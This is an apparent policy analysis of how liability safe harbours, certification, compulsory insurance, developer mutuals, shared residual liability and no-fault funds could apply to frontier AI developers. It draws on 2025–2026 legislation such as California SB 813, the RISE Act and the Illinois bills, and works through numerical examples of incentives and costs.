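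Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then want to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Suppose a strict certifier's rules cost a developer $10 million a year and a lenient one's cost $2 million. If the lenient certifier has a 5% chance each year of losing its licence, choosing it saves a developer money unless losing protection would cost more than $160 million. The threat might deter a leading developer, but a startup with $20 million in assets doesn't have that much to lose.

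Revoking a certifier's licence might also be too severe a penalty to use. If one certifier covered all the leading developers, revocation would expose them all to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. To keep certifiers independent, the plan suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards.

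Ball would also accept a weaker safe harbour that covered only accidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Victims of larger accidents could then sue, but developers would escape liability for the accidents they could most easily pay for. Ball concedes in Hyperdimensional that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. The threshold would therefore keep liability where Ball thinks it works worst. Still, the leading developers can pay for accidents far larger than $500 million, so liability for those would give them some reason to take care.

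### What the critics said in California

In 2025 State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar system for California in SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the first version, which gave much broader protection than Ball's plan. That version shielded deployers as well as developers, and covered everything except intentional misconduct.

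The committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts cars that use it on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might help prove intent. Ball's plan largely avoids this problem because it does not protect deployers or excuse recklessness.

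Other objections apply to both versions. The committee warned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the standard required. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already consider good standards when deciding whether a company was careful. A company that meets good standards therefore has a strong defence without a shield, and a shield based on poor standards would leave victims without compensation.

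Ball answers this kind of argument by saying that developers need to know the rules in advance. Otherwise, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write them one case at a time, and a single bad ruling could delay American AI development by months. But a shield provides certainty only if the standard is clear. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed the bill, partly because it considered terms such as "heightened care" too vague.

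McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. This would help developers much less than the shield, because a victim who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. Legislators later removed the presumption too.

### Where the American proposals stand

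| Proposal | Status | Effect on damages claims |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Introduced in June 2025; still in committee a year later | Would block many claims against developers over professionals' use of AI |
| SB 813 (California) | Law since September 2026 | No shield in the final version |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Proposed in 2026; Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315 | Would have blocked many claims over disasters |
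| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Unsettled |

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* describes a federal bill that would shield developers from liability when their AI makes an error while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client. Its sponsor, Wyoming Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, denied that this was "blanket immunity". Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) says that doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for checking the AI's work, and that developers would have to disclose information about their systems. But if a doctor carefully checked the AI's advice and still missed a hidden error, the patient might be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer. AIP's legislative tracker, *Responsible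 Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors.

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It gives a state agency until January 2028 to start setting up a system for selecting and regulating private organisations that assess AI risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described an earlier version in which the safety standards were voluntary and failing to meet one did not by itself make a company liable.

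The Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish its safety plans and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer that qualified could have owed $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill uses similar thresholds to impose liability instead of removing it.

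US Senate negotiators want to give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could stop the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws. Under one option, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). That would let a government agency enforce the duty without waiting for a victim to sue.

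Whether a federal law that overrides state AI laws also blocks lawsuits depends on its wording. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court decided that a ban on conflicting state "requirements" covered most damages claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat propeller because the federal boating law overrode only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved common-law liability. A Senate bill with wording like the boating law's could replace California's AI regulations without affecting ordinary negligence claims.

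### When certification helps a small developer

Certification is largely a fixed cost, but so is much of the legal expense it could remove. Suppose one developer has $30 million in annual sales and another has $30 billion. Each expects to pay 2% of its sales in damages for misuse. Legal defence costs the small developer $3 million a year and the large one $30 million. In the table, certification is assumed to remove both the damages and the defence costs.

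| | Small developer's cost | Large developer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 12% of sales | 2.1% of sales |
| Certification costs $1 million a year | 3.3% of sales | Almost nothing |
| Certification costs $5 million a year | 16.7% of sales | Almost nothing |

If certification costs $1 million, it helps the small developer more than the large one relative to sales. If it costs $5 million, the small developer does better without it, while the large one still saves about $625 million a year. These averages leave out the value of certainty. A small developer might go years without a lawsuit and then face one that would bankrupt it, so it could reasonably pay more than its average legal costs to avoid that risk.

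The benefit also depends on whether the safe harbour ends lawsuits early, as the 1998 law did for suppliers of implant materials. Under a rebuttable presumption, a small developer might have to pay for certification and still pay lawyers to argue that it had been careful. A full shield would help it more but would also give it less reason to be careful.

Several other choices affect who benefits:

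- Regulators could ask less of smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would vary its duties with a developer's size.
- Small companies could help to write the standards. The July 2026 version of SB 813 reserved a seat on a standards commission for a business with fewer than 100 workers, but the final law relies on working groups instead.
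- A shield could cover deployers that use a certified model. That would spare them legal costs, but they would then have a reason to avoid models from uncertified newcomers.
- Certifiers could write separate standards for open-weight models, as Ball suggests. A rule that every developer must monitor its users would exclude these models.

Congress could help small developers by pre-empting state regulations with a single national rulebook, without blocking any damages claims. If the state rules cost each developer $2 million a year, replacing them would save the small developer 6.7% of its sales and the large one less than 0.01%. Blocking damages claims as well would mostly benefit developers with enough assets to pay them.

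### What has to replace the lawsuits

The FDA's requirements may have kept vaccine companies careful without the threat of lawsuits. Ball would rely on certifiers for AI. Their standards would have to keep up with new models and cover precautions that developers would otherwise take for fear of being sued.

Lawmakers may be able to get developers audited without shielding them from liability. In July 2026, the Illinois governor signed a law that adds reporting requirements for large developers, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire independent auditors every year and give them access to the records they need. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although it gave them no protection from lawsuits. The audits check whether a developer has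 followed the law and its own safety plan, which is less demanding than the high standard of care that Ball wants certifiers to enforce. Still, the companies' support for the bill weakens the argument that developers will accept outside scrutiny only in exchange for immunity.

Auditors would also have to find the internal emails and test results that now come out in court, because victims' lawyers cannot demand them once a judge has dismissed the case. A certifier would need similar access, along with prompt reports of accidents and near misses. Without them, it might keep certifying a developer whose models were already hurting people.

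The Senate draft's duty of care concerns catastrophes, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has emphasised biological and nuclear threats. If the bill also blocked state damages claims over smaller harms, such as fraud or deleted files, neither the new duty nor the threat of a lawsuit would give developers a reason to prevent them. The bill could avoid this gap by pre-empting state law only for risks that federal regulators check.

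Relief could also expire unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft with a three-year limit. Developers could replace their models several times in that period, but a deadline would at least force Congress to check whether the substitute for lawsuits was working.

Even a strict certifier or regulator doesn't compensate victims. If a certified developer's model helps a criminal empty a couple's savings account, the couple can sue the criminal, who may have spent the money. Lawmakers who remove the couple's claim against the developer would have to provide another source of payment, such as compulsory insurance, or leave the couple with the loss.

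## Can insurance or a shared fund make liability work?

Compulsory insurance guarantees victims a source of money and can make a poorly funded developer more careful. In a $20 billion accident, an uninsured developer with $1 billion can lose only $1 billion. If the law requires it to insure against the full $20 billion, it has to pay premiums this year for a loss that may be far off.

Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a monitoring programme costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The programme is worth having because it would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year. The table shows how much the programme would save the developer if premiums equalled the insurer's expected payments.

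| Insurance | Yearly saving from monitoring | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover; the insurer can check the monitoring | $100 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover; the insurer cannot check | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion of cover; the insurer can check | $15 million | No |

If the insurer can't observe how much care the developer takes, insurance removes even the $5 million incentive the developer originally had to monitor. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more and leaving them to pay the first part of any loss. In this example, the cover would also have to reach $5 billion before the monitoring paid for itself.

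Trout reviewed studies of pollution insurance and found that its effect depended on the size of the accident. Firms insured against small, frequent spills sometimes became less careful, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Insurers have more reason to inspect customers whose accidents could lead to very large claims.

Insurance can't replace liability, though. If developers never owe damages, their liability insurers have nothing to pay and no reason to charge careless developers more. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) made this objection to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

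### What insurers cover in 2026

Many business insurance policies cover AI losses only because they don't mention AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call this "silent coverage" and warn that insurers have not priced the risk. Their co-authors include employees of insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Insurers have started to remove this cover. More than 60 applied in 2026 to exclude AI from standard policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use an exclusion,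 and AIG said it had no current plans to do so.

Specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover, but only in small amounts. Armilla AI sells up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million. A $50 million policy would cover 0.25% of the losses from a $20 billion accident.

Insurers are cautious partly because three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses that begin with a fault in the underlying model. A hospital or travel agency would then have to bear some of those losses itself if its contract also limits what it can recover from the developer. Without good records, the insurer and its customer might also be unable to tell whether the model or the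 customer's own settings caused the loss.

The leading developers need far more coverage than these insurers sell. CSIS reports that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

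OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using captives, insurance companies that cover only their parent company. A captive can help its parent set money aside and buy insurance from larger insurers. But it relies mainly on the parent's money, and its inspectors answer to the company they inspect.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried about the gaps in cover, and expect an AI insurance market to develop as the one for cyberattacks did. That seems plausible for ordinary losses, since specialist policies already exist, but the CSIS report notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The report recommends licensed private certifiers to help insurers, like those first proposed in California's SB 813. Fathom sponsored both that bill and the CSIS research.

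### One insurer owned by the developers

Trout proposes requiring the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as biological weapons attacks or critical infrastructure failures. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it does not own. Trout's employer, AIUC, could benefit from greater demand for AI insurance, but it did not fund the research.

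A requirement to buy $100 million of general AI cover would be easier to meet, but Trout thinks it would achieve little because insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst disasters and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. An insurer with $2 billion at stake for each customer, by contrast, would have to study the danger before anything went wrong.

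Finding an insurer willing to take that risk is difficult. Trout expects, based on conversations with people in the industry, that a few insurers might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Developers might be unable to buy cover much above $500 million.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like the one that covers American reactor owners for damage to their own plants. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to the members. If the developers failed to create one, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects such an association to cost developers more than a mutual would and to do less for safety.

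If each of a mutual's three members paid $120 million a year, the mutual would need more than five years to collect enough for a single $2 billion claim. Until then, it would depend on other insurers or on its members' promises to pay more after an accident.

A single insurer could improve safety, because competing insurers have less reason to teach customers to prevent accidents. Once a customer is safer, a rival that contributed nothing can offer it a lower premium. But under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might discourage higher safety standards. Courts often judge a company's care by what others in its industry do, so higher standards at one company could make the insurer's other customers look careless. Strict liability would remove that reason to keep standards low.

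### What cyber insurance did for security

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurance would improve computer security, because insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little for security.

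Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. Most based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry instead of its security, so improving security did little to lower the bill. They also struggled to learn from past attacks because many companies never reported them and hackers changed their methods. Insurers sometimes avoided collecting details of an incident because victims' lawyers might use them against the customer.

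Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI systems, which change even faster and are harder to assess. They want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits instead of waiting for insurers to make AI safer.

Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be hard, but says a government agency would have the same difficulty. An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic safeguards, even if it can't calculate exactly how much they reduce the risk. Cyber insurers sometimes refuse to cover customers who protect their accounts with only a password. Even a premium based only on a developer's size would make growth more expensive, which could discourage the developer from releasing risky products too widely.

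That last argument is about changing the developer's activity level, which wouldn't make each use of its model safer. Trout's stronger point is that a mutual would insure only a few developers, so it could examine each one closely. Cyber insurers competed to sell policies to many businesses, so their record is a better guide to insurance for businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and travel agencies, than to a mutual for developers. AIUC is trying to avoid the weakness of questionnaires by requiring its customers to pass independent tests every three months, but its safety standard dates only from 2025.

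### Making rivals cover the shortfall

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. The idea comes from the associations that American states use to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer would have a reason to monitor its rivals, because it might have to pay for a disaster they caused.

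Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets does $70 billion of harm. It loses everything, leaving three rivals to cover the remaining $60 billion.

| Rival | Assets | Share of the three rivals' sales | Payment if split equally | Payment if split by market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 billion | 60% | $20 billion | $36 billion |
| B | $100 billion | 30% | $20 billion | $18 billion |
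| C | $15 billion | 10% | $20 billion | $6 billion |

An equal split would bankrupt C and leave another $5 billion for A, B or the victims to bear. Splitting the bill by market share would keep C in business, but A would pay almost twice as much.

Suppose the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and better safeguards costing $12 million a year would have halved that chance. The developer would have saved only $5 million a year on average, so it would not have bought them. If rivals split the shortfall by market share, A would save $18 million a year and would gain even if it paid for the safeguards alone. If they split it equally, each rival would save less than $12 million, so at least two would have to share the cost.

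The rule gives the risky developer no new reason to be careful, because the developer can still lose no more than its $10 billion. The rule can make that developer more careful only if its rivals can influence it. Friedman suggests that they could agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors and share tools for controlling AI. But a developer might refuse to let its competitors' inspectors see its unreleased models, and the proposal gives the competitors no clear power to require access.

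Friedman would have safer developers pay a smaller share of the bill. The suggested formula could be based on the size of a developer's models, its computing power use and its AI revenue. Those figures measure a developer's size more than how careful it is. A company that doubled its safety spending would still owe the same share if those figures didn't change.

If rivals started paying before the responsible developer ran out of money, that developer would have less to lose from an accident. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the developer pay until its money is gone. But Friedman also worries about bankrupting a company that might be close to an important safety breakthrough, so rivals might instead lend it the money and demand repayment later. That would reduce the disruption but also make the accident less costly for the company's shareholders.

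Shared liability would still leave victims of the largest disasters without full compensation. The three rivals' combined $315 billion would cover only about 2% of another $16 trillion pandemic. Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, discuss a layered system similar to the one for American nuclear reactors, with the federal government covering losses above the industry's share. They also suggest that the government could give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous AI capabilities, which no private company could run.

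### A fund for AI victims

Another possibility is a no-fault fund for AI victims, financed by a levy on developers. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes related proposals that would put less emphasis on fault when it is hard to establish what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. A fund could also spend less on lawyers. Ball cites estimates that about 50% of the money from tort lawsuits reaches victims, compared with 85% in the vaccine programme.

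Lawmakers would first have to decide which losses qualified. A fund for anyone harmed by AI might face claims from an investor who followed a chatbot's bad advice and from passengers stranded by the November outages. A narrower fund could pay only bystanders, and only for physical injuries and computer break-ins by AI agents. It could require claimants to show that an AI system was involved, but not that its developer was careless. A hospital could then qualify if an agent had damaged its computers, while a business with a bad AI-written advertisement would have to rely on its contract.

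A flat levy does little to reward care. Suppose two developers each have 100 million users. The careful one causes $10 million of harm a year and the careless one causes $50 million. A levy of 30 cents per user covers all the harm, but each developer pays $30 million.

If the careless developer adopts its rival's precautions, total harm falls to $20 million and the fund can cut the levy to 10 cents. The developer saves $20 million, half the harm it prevented, because its rival saves the other half. A developer with 1% of the market would get 1% of the savings from its own precautions. If the levy never changed, a developer would save nothing by taking precautions.

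Trout argues that this type of fund creates the worst moral hazard of any insurance arrangement, citing the US oil spill fund, which is financed mainly by a fixed tax per barrel. Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation. Charging careless developers more would help with frequent accidents, but not with disasters too rare to have left a record. Lawmakers could also let the fund sue a careless developer to recover what it had paid victims. That would restore some of the incentive to take care, but it would also bring back some of the legal costs the fund was meant to avoid.

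A small developer that charges its users could afford a levy based on use more easily than a large fixed fee. Like liability, the levy would be harder on developers of free models, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download. Foreign developers might not pay at all, leaving other developers to compensate the foreign developers' victims.

### What it would cost to enter

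A $2 billion policy with a 6% premium would cost $120 million a year. That is 0.24% of sales for a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, but more than the total sales of a developer with $100 million. Trout suggests that if smaller developers had to insure too, their required cover could grow with their activity. If cover were proportional to sales, the smaller developer would need only $4 million of it, costing $240,000 a year. The developer could afford that, but $4 million of cover would do little to restore incentives if its model could cause a $20 billion accident.

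If a newcomer can't afford a premium that reflects the harm its model is likely to cause, the model may not be worth running, and the newcomer's exclusion doesn't necessarily mean the rule is too strict. But insurers also charge for uncertainty. If the true chance of a $2 billion claim is 1% a year, the expected payment is only $20 million, and the other $100 million of a $120 million premium covers uncertainty, expenses and profit. Premiums that high could keep out developers whose models would have done more good than harm. A mutual that returned its surplus would reduce this problem if newcomers could join.

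If developers needed insurance from a single mutual before they could release a frontier model, the established companies that owned the mutual might be able to keep competitors out. They could demand tests that only a large company could afford, or refuse to insure a developer that published its model's weights. Lawmakers could require the mutual to accept anyone who met a published standard and let rejected developers appeal to a regulator. Trout ranks a joint underwriting association below a mutual for safety, but it might be fairer to newcomers because the insurance companies running it would not compete with them.

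Friedman's proposal gives established companies another reason to keep out a newcomer with little money, since they might have to pay for its accidents. A regulator would struggle to tell a reasonable fear of a $60 billion bill from an excuse to protect market share.

Developers that meet to discuss safety could also agree to compete less. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt. The exemption could cover test methods and accident reports but not prices. Release dates would be harder to deal with, because an agreement to test for three more months might prevent a disaster or might only protect the companies' existing products from competition.

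Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms compete for clients while insuring one another through mutuals. But there are far more large law firms than leading AI developers, and companies generally collude more easily when there are only three or four of them.
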